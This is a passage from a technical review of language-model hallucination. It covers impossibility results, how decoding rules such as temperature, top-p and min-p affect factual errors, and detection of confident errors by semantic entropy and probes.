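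*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that for most interesting lists of languages, no text generator of the usual kind can meet two requirements at once as its training set grows: that it can output every valid text it hasn't seen, which the paper calls breadth, and that it can output nothing else. The proof assumes that the training examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an opponent. It applies to any list from which no program can learn to name the right language.

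This is because such a generator would make it possible to name the language after all. One could check, text by text, what the generator can produce and compare the results with each candidate language. Every wrong candidate would eventually disagree with the results, leaving only the right one. The check is possible for any generator that writes one token at a time and does a finite amount of computation for each, even if it uses other programs as tools. Later work by Charikar and Pabbaraju, which Kalavasis and colleagues describe, found lists for which the result holds without this condition.

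Valid examples alone can't correct a guess that is too broad. If a program guesses that all whole numbers are valid when only the even ones are, every valid example will fit its guess. A single odd number labelled invalid would expose the mistake. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with both valid and invalid examples, validity and breadth are achievable together for every countable list of languages. They take this as theoretical support for giving models feedback on their errors after pretraining. The support holds only in principle, because the theorem assumes that examples keep coming until they have ruled out every wrong language that matters.

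As with innovation, the definitions concern which texts a model can produce, not how probable those texts are. A model that samples from an unaltered softmax can output any text, so it has perfect breadth but fails on validity, no matter how improbable its false statements are. A model that never erred but could not produce one particular valid sentence would lack breadth.

Kalavasis and colleagues found that allowing a finite number of gaps doesn't help a generator whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing, but allowing larger gaps does. They report that Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei have since designed an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial fraction of the language.

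*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies how often a program errs, not just whether it does. It proves that for every hallucination rate, there is some list of languages for which a program can achieve that rate but no program can achieve a lower one. The lists were constructed for the proof, so they don't provide an estimate for English or for any set of real facts. The paper leaves open when a program can gain breadth by accepting more errors.

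### Truths constructed to contradict a model

The broadest claim of inevitability comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can and can't compute. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) represents the truth as a function f that gives the right answer to every question, and defines hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the answer f gives.

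Their proof uses an old technique called diagonalisation. They put all the models in one numbered list, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and all possible questions in another. They then define f so that the right answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. For example, if model 0 answers "yes" to question 0, the right answer is "no". Every model is then wrong about at least one question. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a single error could be negligible, and they also prove that f can contradict every model on infinitely many questions. One way to define such an f is to go through the questions, returning to each model infinitely often and making the right answer differ from that model's each time.

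The proof is valid, and it applies whatever a model's size, design or training data. But it constructs the truth, f, from the models' answers. It shows that for any such list of models there is some possible truth about which they all make mistakes, and gives no reason to think that the truth about capital cities or birthdays is of that kind. A program that isn't on the list can even compute f.

Later papers restate the argument but do not always keep to this limit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that a model will always hallucinate on some specific queries, however large or well trained it is, though it mentions that the proof assumes a truth defined outside the set of models. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) calls the constructed function a "nemesis". In its version, the right answer to the question chosen for each model is anything except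 that model's most probable answer, so the model's second choice would have been right.

Kalavasis and colleagues object that Xu and colleagues allow so many possible truths that it is easy to prove falsehoods unavoidable. They compare the problem to predicting the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones when either digit can always come next, so that no amount of past data would help.

The abstaining table also shows that the theorem must count "I don't know" as an error on at least some questions. Otherwise, a model that always gave that answer would never hallucinate, whatever the truth was. Kalai and colleagues don't count abstention as an error. They accept that some questions, such as a request to decode an encrypted message, are beyond any practical computer, but "I don't know" is a valid reply to those too. The two papers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable largely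 because they define it differently.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, strengthen the negative result by proving that there is a single assignment of acceptable answers for which every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. But they argue that such errors can be made so improbable that they don't explain the practical problems people have with language models.

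A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still have a very low error rate. Suppose it is right about every question of up to 1,000 characters and wrong about every longer one. If only one in a million of the questions people ask is longer than that, its error rate is one in a million. More generally, if people's questions come from a fixed distribution, some finite set of questions accounts for at least 99.9999% of what they ask. A model with a table of right answers to that set would have an error rate of at most one in a million, however many other questions it got wrong.

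That still leaves about a thousand errors a day for a service that answers a billion questions. Someone also has to know the right answers to put in the table. Unlike diagonalisation, the missing mass can set a lower limit on the error rate, because it measures how often people ask questions whose answers aren't in the training data.

### What each result rules out

The results differ in what they assume about truth and about the model, and only some of them limit how often errors occur.

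| Result | Main assumptions | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration bound (Kalai and Vempala; Kalai and colleagues) | Arbitrary facts and a calibrated model | An error rate far below the singleton rate, given enough data and many wrong answers per question | No errors, if a model gives up calibration and abstains when it lacks the answer |
| Innovation (Das and Srivastava) | True statements are sparse, and all unseen ones are equally likely to be true | With high probability, a hallucination rate far below the innovation rate | No errors in a model that only repeats its training data; true new statements where a pattern allows inference |
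| Generation in the limit (Kleinberg and Mullainathan) | A countable list of possible languages, and every valid text eventually appears | Nothing, since the result is positive | Only valid new text after some finite but unknown number of examples |
| Breadth trade-off (Kalavasis and colleagues) | A list from which no program can learn to name the language using valid examples alone | The ability to produce every valid text and no invalid ones | Valid text with gaps; full breadth without errors if the training data also include labelled invalid examples |
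| Diagonalisation (Xu and colleagues; Suzuki and colleagues) | A truth constructed to contradict the models, with abstention sometimes counted as an error | A right answer to every question | An error rate close to zero on the questions people ask |

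## What decoding choices can and cannot remove

A decoding rule determines which tokens a program may pick from the model's next-token distribution, and how often. It can make an unlikely token rarer or impossible without retraining. But its only input is the probabilities, so it treats a true answer and a false one the same if they have the same probability.

### The rules and the errors they target

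Temperature changes every probability and removes none. The program divides each logit by a number T before it applies the softmax:

probability of a token = exp(its logit ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(logit ÷ T) over all tokens

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the program squares the probabilities, so a token that was ten times as likely as another becomes a hundred times as likely. At T = 2 it takes square roots, and the ratio falls from ten to about three. Low temperatures make unlikely tokens of every kind rarer. High temperatures are used to add variety, but they also make errors from unlikely tokens more common.

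As the temperature T approaches zero, the probability of sampling the most likely token approaches 1. Greedy decoding is the limiting case and always takes that token. It is meant to prevent all errors that come from random sampling.

Truncation rules keep some tokens, set the probability of the rest to zero, and rescale the remaining probabilities so they sum to one. The rules differ in which tokens they keep.

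Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, which removes the unlikely ones far down the list. Holtzman and colleagues point out that no single k suits every context. After "My name is", hundreds of names are reasonable, and a small k excludes most of them. When only one or two tokens fit, a large k keeps many that don't, and rescaling the kept probabilities to sum to one makes those unsuitable tokens slightly more likely than before.

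Their own rule, nucleus or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens for which

sum of P(x) over the kept tokens ≥ p

The set grows where many tokens are plausible and shrinks where few are. Top-p targets the unreliable tail.

Locally typical sampling, the proposal of Meister and colleagues, uses the distribution's entropy H, which is the average of −log P(x) over draws from it. The rule ranks tokens by

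|−log P(x) − H|

and keeps those with the smallest values until their total probability reaches a chosen τ. It targets tokens that are much more surprising than average, and also tokens that are much more predictable, which can make a text dull. It is therefore the only rule here that can drop the most likely token.

Eta sampling, from Hewitt and colleagues, drops tokens whose probability is below

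η = min(ε, √ε × exp(−H))

where ε is a small number such as 0.0009. It targets the probability that smoothing gives to senseless words, and the second term protects sensible words when there are very many of them. If 5,000 tokens were equally likely, each would have 0.02%, and a fixed cut-off of 0.09% would remove them all. The entropy lowers the cut-off to 0.0006%, so they all stay.

Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced for high temperatures, ties the cut-off to the most likely token. It keeps a token if

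P(x) ≥ p_base × (the probability of the most likely token)

and they recommend a p_base between 0.05 and 0.1.

After "The capital of Ghana is", GPT-2 gives "Acc" a probability of 99% and "Ab" 0.68%, and these rules differ in whether they remove the plausible but wrong "Ab". Top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.1 would both keep only "Acc". Top-k with k = 50 would keep "Ab" too, as would eta sampling with ε = 0.0009, because 0.68% is well above its cut-off. A temperature of 0.5 without truncation would reduce the frequency of "Ab" from about once in 150 draws to about once in 21,000.

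### Why stray tokens are the easy case

In the smoothing example, 100 sensible tokens shared about 95% of the probability, and 49,900 senseless tokens had a probability of one in a million each. Suppose the sensible tokens are equally likely. Top-k with k = 100 removes every senseless token. A temperature of 0.5 reduces the senseless tokens' share from one draw in 20 to one in about 180,000, so a text of 500 tokens has a 0.3% chance of containing one.

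Raising the temperature to 2 instead increases the senseless tokens' combined probability to 84%. This temperature takes the square root of each probability before rescaling, which turns one in a million into one in a thousand, and there are many senseless tokens. Top-p at 0.9 hardly helps. The sensible tokens now have only 16% of the probability, so top-p includes senseless ones until the total reaches 90%, and about 82% of draws are still senseless. Min-p at 0.1 removes all the senseless tokens, because it drops any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one, and each senseless token is only about a hundredth as likely.

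Decoding can remove the errors that the outlier argument describes if the wrong tokens are much less likely than the right ones.

### When the most likely answer is false

Suppose a question has one true answer and ten false ones, each a single token. In case A, the model gives the true answer a probability of 70% and each false answer 3%. In case B, it gives the true answer 20%, one false answer 35%, and each of the other nine 5%. The table shows how often each decoding rule produces a false answer.

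| Decoding rule | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sampling | 30% | 80% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.8% | 78% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 4% | 64% |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 0% | 64% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 23% | 78% |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 30% | 80% |
| Min-p, p_base = 0.1 | 0% | 80% |

At a temperature of 0.5, each answer's weight is its probability squared. In case A, the true answer has a weight of 0.7² = 0.49 and the ten false ones together have 10 × 0.03² = 0.009, so a false answer comes up 0.009 ÷ 0.499, or 1.8%, of the time. In case B, the leading false answer has a weight of 0.1225, the true one has 0.04 and the other nine together have 0.0225, so the true answer comes up 0.04 ÷ 0.185, or 22%, of the time. Top-p at 0.5 keeps the two leading answers in case B, because the first has a probability of only 35%, and the true one then comes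 up 0.20 ÷ 0.55, or 36%, of the time.

Sharpening brings the error rate close to zero only when the true answer is the most likely one. In case B, mild sharpening helps slightly because it takes probability from the nine least likely answers. The error rate is lowest, at 77%, when the temperature is about 0.63. Below that temperature, the true answer loses probability to the leading false one, and the error rate rises to 90% at a temperature of 0.25.

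Lowering the temperature slightly from T = 1 raises the probability of the true answer if −log P(true) is less than the entropy H, and lowers it if −log P(true) is greater. In case B, −log P(true) is 1.61 and H is 2.04, so a slight reduction helps. If the true answer were instead one of those with 5% probability, −log P(true) would be 3.0, and any reduction in temperature would make the true answer less likely.

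Locally typical sampling has the lowest error rate in case B because it drops the leading answer as too predictable. With τ = 0.2 it would keep only the true answer and never be wrong. But it would keep that answer even if it were false and the leading one true.

If the probabilities are calibrated, the most likely answer is still the best choice over many questions, as in the earlier example of French and Belgian people with the same surname. On questions with case B's distribution, greedy decoding would then be wrong 65% of the time and unaltered sampling 81.5%. Case B itself is a single question on which the model's most likely answer is false, so greedy decoding never gets it right.

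If the model gives every answer equal probability, as with a stranger's birthday, truncation and temperature don't change its error rate on average. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps 329 of the 365 dates, regardless of which one is correct, and the model is still wrong 99.7% of the time.

Greedy decoding can help here if the model also gives some probability to "I don't know". Suppose that reply has a probability of 10% and the dates share the other 90% evenly. Each of the 31 possible days then has about 3% as the first token, so greedy decoding starts the refusal, whereas unaltered sampling gives a date nine times in ten. This works because the probability of a false answer is spread over many dates. If a single false date had 35%, greedy decoding would choose that date instead.

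### Tests of factual accuracy

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) measured how decoding affects factual errors. They prompted base models of five sizes, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, with 16,000 sentences, half true and half false. A program then picked out the names and similar items in each continuation and counted those missing from the relevant Wikipedia article.

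With true prompts, the largest model had an error rate of 33.3% by this measure using top-p sampling at 0.9, and 20.9% using greedy decoding. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the rates were 52.4% and 39.9%. Greedy decoding thus cut the error rate by over a third in the larger model and about a quarter in the smaller.

Lee and colleagues then examined the errors that remained in the largest model's greedy output. In one, the model said Gayle Forman wrote the novel behind the film *The Best of Me*. It was written by Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. In another, the model made up the claim that an actor's father was a Lutheran minister. As in case B, these false statements came from the most likely tokens.

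The percentages are rough because the program counted any name missing from the article as an error, even if the statement was true. Its results correlated well with the judgements of one of the researchers, an expert (−0.77), but less well with the majority view of three annotators (−0.46). Comparing greedy decoding with top-p also doesn't isolate the effect of random sampling, because the two methods produced different kinds of text. About 16% of the largest model's greedy continuations ended in repetition, compared with 0.1% under top-p.

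To get fewer errors without so much repetition, Lee and colleagues proposed factual-nucleus sampling, which lowers p as a sentence goes on:

p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast the threshold falls, and ω is its minimum. They reasoned that almost any opening can lead to a true sentence, but fewer words keep it true towards the end. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold falls to about 0.35 at the tenth token and reaches its minimum at the twelfth, then returns to 0.9 for the next sentence.

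With these settings, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's error rate was 42.1%, close to that of greedy decoding, and 7% of its continuations ended in repetition, compared with 33% under greedy decoding. The method also made fewer errors than ordinary top-p at the same diversity. But the method depends on where facts appear in a sentence. If a sentence opens with "In 1961", the date is the second token, where p is still 0.81.

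*REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tries to distinguish two reasons for a flat next-word distribution. After a full stop, the distribution is flat because many next words are fine. After "The screenwriter was", there may be only one right name, and the distribution is flat because the model hasn't learned it. The two distributions can have the same shape, so a decoding rule that uses only the shape can't tell them apart.

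They used the fact that larger models tend to have lower entropy. If entropy keeps falling with model size, much of the smaller model's uncertainty is probably due to its own limits. A small extra model with 70 million parameters predicts how the entropy would fall and what value it would approach in an infinitely large model. The difference d between the predicted entropy of the actual model and this limit sets the threshold for top-p:

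p = exp(−d ÷ T)

where T is an adjustable number, separate from the temperature of the softmax. With T = 2, a difference of 0 gives p = 1, which keeps every token, and a difference of 3 gives p = 0.22.

Chang and colleagues tested this on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using 14,000 prompts from the earlier test. REAL sampling had better factual scores than top-p, eta and locally typical sampling at the same level of diversity. In a human evaluation, two workers compared continuations of each of 100 prompts. On factual accuracy, REAL sampling won 26% of the comparisons against top-p, lost 20.5% and tied the rest, but the difference between wins and losses wasn't statistically significant.

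The workers did find that REAL sampling combined with contrastive decoding had a significant advantage over top-p. Contrastive decoding adjusts the probabilities by comparing a large model's logits with a small one's. The combination won 35.5% of comparisons with top-p on accuracy and lost 21.5%, but against contrastive decoding alone it won 23.5% and lost 23%. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to come from changing the probabilities rather than from choosing a better cut-off.

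Chang and colleagues also prove that their threshold is at most g^(1/T), where g is the ideal threshold, the one that separates right tokens from wrong ones. The proof assumes that the most likely tokens are right, which excludes case B. It guarantees a threshold no higher than the ideal only when T is at most 1. With T = 2, as in the human evaluation, and an ideal threshold of 0.5, the limit is 0.71.

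Both teams worked with base models. Post-training changes a model's probabilities, so their numbers are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a current chatbot. But greedy decoding left errors behind because the most likely continuation was sometimes false, and it will do the same in any model where that happens.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p produces better and more varied text than other rules, especially at high temperatures. In their example, the model completes a sentence saying that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At a temperature of 3, the probability of "light" falls to 34.4%, and top-p still allows "water" and "moisture", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

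In this example the program applies the temperature before min-p, and the order matters. If it applied min-p first, with a p_base of 0.1, the cut-off would be 9.8% and only "light" would remain, so no temperature could change the outcome.

They also tested accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Mistral 7B, a small open model that wrote out its reasoning. These are the percentages of right answers:

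| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p at 0.9 | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

At high temperatures, min-p preserved some accuracy where top-p preserved almost none, as we would expect from the smoothing example. But the best result in the table came at the lowest temperature, where the two methods were about equal. A user who wanted correct answers would lower the temperature instead of changing the truncation rule.

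On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, min-p scored 24.6% at a temperature of 3, while top-p scored 0.5%. Guessing would give 25%, and min-p's highest score, at a temperature of 0.7, was only 29.2%. At a temperature of 3, min-p mainly kept the model answering with one of the options, which isn't much evidence that it preserved knowledge.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that it doesn't support the claims. Participants in the original human evaluation rated stories for quality and diversity, but the original paper omitted the ratings of stories written without truncation, a third of the data. Schaeffer and his co-authors ran twelve tests, comparing min-p with the two alternatives on both ratings at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five tests, but after a correction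 for the number of tests, it was significantly better only in quality against untruncated sampling at a temperature of 3.

They then tested Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on GSM8K, using 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six settings for each truncation rule. They compared the rules by the best score each achieved among an equal number of randomly chosen settings, and min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test, and min-p scored higher on 2 of 12 models.

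Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study with different settings and longer stories. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p was better in that study only under conditions where its own scores were lower than under other conditions, so someone who wanted the best stories would not choose them.

The two sides partly measured different things. Taking a rule's best result across many settings measures how well it can do after tuning, while comparing rules at a fixed high temperature measures how badly they can fail. Min-p may well fail less at high temperatures and still offer no advantage to someone free to choose the temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data, as they read them, weakly support a benefit at high temperatures, where all results are worse. They also say more research would be needed to establish that all rules perform alike after equal tuning.

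### Truncation in a long chain of reasoning

The adaptive truncation that Dia applied while training a reasoning model works on logits, not probabilities. It keeps a token if

its logit > the highest logit − n × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of all the logits at that step. The program selects the tokens before it applies the temperature, so the temperature doesn't affect which ones stay. It raises n when the entropy is high, so that more tokens stay where many continuations are plausible, and it can also switch truncation off.

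The average gains grew with the length of the answers, but they varied widely between tasks. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the score rose by 7 points on a mathematics competition and by more than 10 points on a test of following detailed instructions. It rose by only 0.9 points on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the hard science questions, and by 0.6 on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the gains were 0 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.2 on MMLU Pro.

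Dia suggests that truncation has fewer opportunities to help when a question has one short answer. This is consistent with the difference between stray tokens and false answers. Truncation reduces the thousands of chances for an unlikely token to cause an error in a long solution, but it does little when the model has learned the wrong fact. Other explanations are possible because the truncation rule also influenced the model's training.

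### The most probable text can be empty or repetitive

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which may not produce the most likely text. Suppose a model gives "15 June" a probability of 40%, "3 March" 30% and "3 May" 30%. The first token then has a 60% chance of being "3", so greedy decoding gives a date in March or May, even though "15 June" is the most likely answer.

Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at every step. But searching harder for the mode can make the output much worse. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the exact mode for a model that translated English into German. Each added token lowers a text's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far. This made exact search possible, but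 it was still too slow for everyday use.

The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 test sentences. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, greedy decoding scored 29.3 and beam search with ten partial texts scored 30.3. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored only 2.1. Beam search scored well because it failed to find that translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

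An empty translation contains only the token that ends the text. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, has a total probability of only 1.2%, so the empty translation is more probable if the end token has a probability of 2% at the first step. Greedy decoding avoids the empty translation because some ordinary word has a probability above 2% at that step.

Stahlberg and Byrne consider this a serious failure of the model. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, the most probable one was often still much too short. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (*MAP's not dead yet*, 2023) reply that even a perfect model could have such a mode. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but a small share of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract has a tiny probability, so one of the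 bad texts becomes the mode once their combined share exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Sampling from this model would almost never produce that text.

The explanations are compatible. With Stahlberg and Byrne's strongest translation model, the most probable output was empty for 25.8% of sentences, half the share for their main model, so a better model does help. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable translation of a given length was nearly always fluent and relevant, although they could search only up to 12 tokens. They also found that the most probable output of LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. Most of the other prompts asked for a single fact, so taking the most probable text is less risky for a short factual question than for an essay.

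Sampling is most vulnerable to many different errors that are each unlikely, whereas a search for the mode is most vulnerable to a single bad output that keeps recurring. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A perfect model of these stories would make ten spelling mistakes per sample on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 would have none. (The paper gives this chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The mode has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong.

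Repetition is the other common result of choosing likely text. When Holtzman and colleagues used beam search with GPT-2 to continue a story about unicorns, the text repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more likely. When the search kept 64 or more partial texts at each step, it tended to stop before writing anything.

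### True statements that decoding removes

Truncation removes true statements along with false ones. A cut-off of 0.09%, for example, would stop GPT-2 from ever continuing "My name is" with "Avery". Dia cites recent work suggesting that standard truncation rules can exclude plausible words, and recommends checking for this.

Losing a right answer to truncation matters most when something outside the model could recognise it, such as a program that checks proofs or runs code. If the right answer has a probability of 1%, a hundred samples from the model's unaltered distribution have a 63% chance of including it, but sampling can never produce it if truncation has removed one of its tokens.

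Greedy decoding has the same effect on everything except its first choice, and it also reduces variety. Lee and colleagues measured diversity across ten continuations of each prompt, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 0.88 with top-p and 0.05 with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding can't score above about 0.1 on this measure because it produces the same continuation all ten times.

Low temperatures also make a false answer harder to notice. In case B, the leading false answer comes up in 35% of unaltered samples, so a user who asks several times will probably see different answers and may become suspicious. At a temperature of 0.25, the same false answer comes up 90% of the time.

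## Why some falsehoods are stated with high confidence

A low temperature can make a model give the same false answer nearly every time, but some false answers are that consistent even when a program samples from the model's unmodified distribution. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays, so anyone who asked again could see that its answers conflicted. But someone who gets the same false answer ten times may reasonably take the consistency as a sign that the answer is right.

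An error is arbitrary if it changes when someone repeats the question, and stable if it recurs. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations, and treat them separately from errors a model makes consistently because of its training data or a systematic failure of reasoning.

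The border between the two kinds depends on the number of samples and the temperature used in testing. If a false answer has probability p and the samples are independent, the chance that k samples all give it is pᵏ. For fifteen samples, this is 3.5% when p is 80%, 46% when p is 95% and 86% when p is 99%. If the false answer has probability 80%, the true one has 20%, and each is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the false answer's probability to 94% and the chance of all fifteen samples giving it from 3.5% to 40%.

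### Semantic entropy

Comparing the wording of repeated answers is a poor test of agreement. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three different texts, and ordinary entropy counts them as disagreement. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between meanings instead. It takes four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues took ten, at a temperature of 1 with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50.
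2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model judges this.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the probabilities aren't available, use each group's share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −sum over groups c of P(c) × ln P(c)

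If all ten answers mean the same thing, the result is 0. If they fall into groups of four, three, two and one, it is 1.28. Ten different birthdays give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples when the calculation uses each group's share of the answers. A system can decline to answer whenever the value is above some limit.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on models of the time with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions and one set of math problems. They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect measure. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

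They also adapted the method to longer texts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split these into 150 factual claims, and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

The grouping step can raise false alarms. Llama 2 sometimes said a British television service launched in 1998 and sometimes said it launched on 1 October 1998, and the method treated these as different answers.

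The sampling settings also hide some disagreement. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 90%. If a false answer depends on one such token, all ten samples will contain it, and semantic entropy will be zero whether the token's probability was 90% or 99.99%.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help with systematic errors. It outperformed a rival method that could detect other kinds of error as well as confabulations, and they infer from this that confabulations were a principal kind of error. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the rival may have done worse for other reasons, and the researchers had withheld the source passages for the questions, partly to induce confabulations.

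### Errors that survive repetition

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated stable errors from errors that varied between samples. They counted an error as stable if fifteen samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the greedy answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on stable errors, depending on the model and the questions, and between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied.

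This failure results partly from how the researchers selected the errors, because they chose ones on which the samples agreed. A score below 0.5 means the method rated the wrong answers as more reliable than the right ones. This can happen because the samples always agreed on these wrong answers but sometimes disagree on right ones.

The study's other results are more informative because they come from methods that don't compare samples. An answer's token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63 on stable errors and 0.65 to 0.86 on varying ones. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict errors from the model's hidden state, scored 0.75 to 0.86 on stable errors when its training and test questions came from the same set. The hidden state therefore contained some evidence of stable errors that the output probabilities mostly lacked.

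Tan and colleagues also compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many stable errors, or slightly more, so stable errors made up a larger share of the total.

Estimates of how common it is for errors to recur across repeated samples depend on the denominator. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical outputs in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some datasets nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of false answers and the second is a share of unanimous answers.

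GPT-4.1, a stronger model, also gave consistent but wrong answers to hard questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites earlier work by Ding, which found that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA Diamond when more than 80% of its samples agreed. The questions are multiple-choice, and some agreement on such questions comes from an option's position instead of its content. In the same work, shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

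### Where stable errors come from

The training text contains mistakes. Cross-entropy rewards a model for reproducing the proportions in its text, so a myth that 95% of the relevant passages repeat should get a probability of about 95%. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and found an AUROC of only 0.58, while probes of the hidden state reached 0.77 to 0.92. Kalai and colleagues say that post-training reduces some errors of this kind, including conspiracy theories.

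Shared misconceptions are unlikely to explain most stable errors, though. If they did, models trained on similar web text should make the same errors, but Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable one. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama model is five times as large and may have learned more of the answers. Tan and colleagues leave open what causes stable errors.

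A strong association with something similar may also cause confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training text and so lead some models to a wrong answer. Text that compares the two materials presumably calls lead the heavier one, and a model that relies on that association will answer "lead" every time. A model that credited a film's source novel to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books, may have made the same type of error. Both explanations are plausible, but neither error was traced to particular passages in the training data.

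A model may also lack a skill, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, answering either "2" or "3". If each answer came up five times, the semantic entropy would be 0.69, the same as for a model that gives the right answer half the time and one wrong answer the other half. The disagreement would have revealed a problem, but a majority vote could not have solved it because both answers were wrong.

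Written reasoning solved this problem for DeepSeek-R1, but it may make the remaining errors harder to notice. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* concludes that reasoning makes errors more consistent across samples. It also cites separate work in which reasoning raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

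A model can confidently give a false answer even when it has the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, began with questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy attempt and five samples. They then put each question in a new context and kept the cases where the greedy answer became wrong.

They used two contexts. In one, the writer sounds like a child asking for help with a big school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test, and the model has to supply Bob's answers.

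The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations that the new contexts produced were above the certainty threshold.

"High certainty" is too strong a term for some of these cases. For the base version of Mistral 7B, with questions in the child's voice, the threshold was a probability of only 50%, and about 20% of hallucinations exceeded it. The post-trained version is better evidence of high certainty, because about 20% of its hallucinations had a probability of at least 90%.

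Of the trivia questions on which the Llama base model made a confident error in at least one of the two contexts, 27% had one in both. The overlap was under 4% for randomly chosen groups of hallucinations of the same size, so the confident errors weren't just noise.

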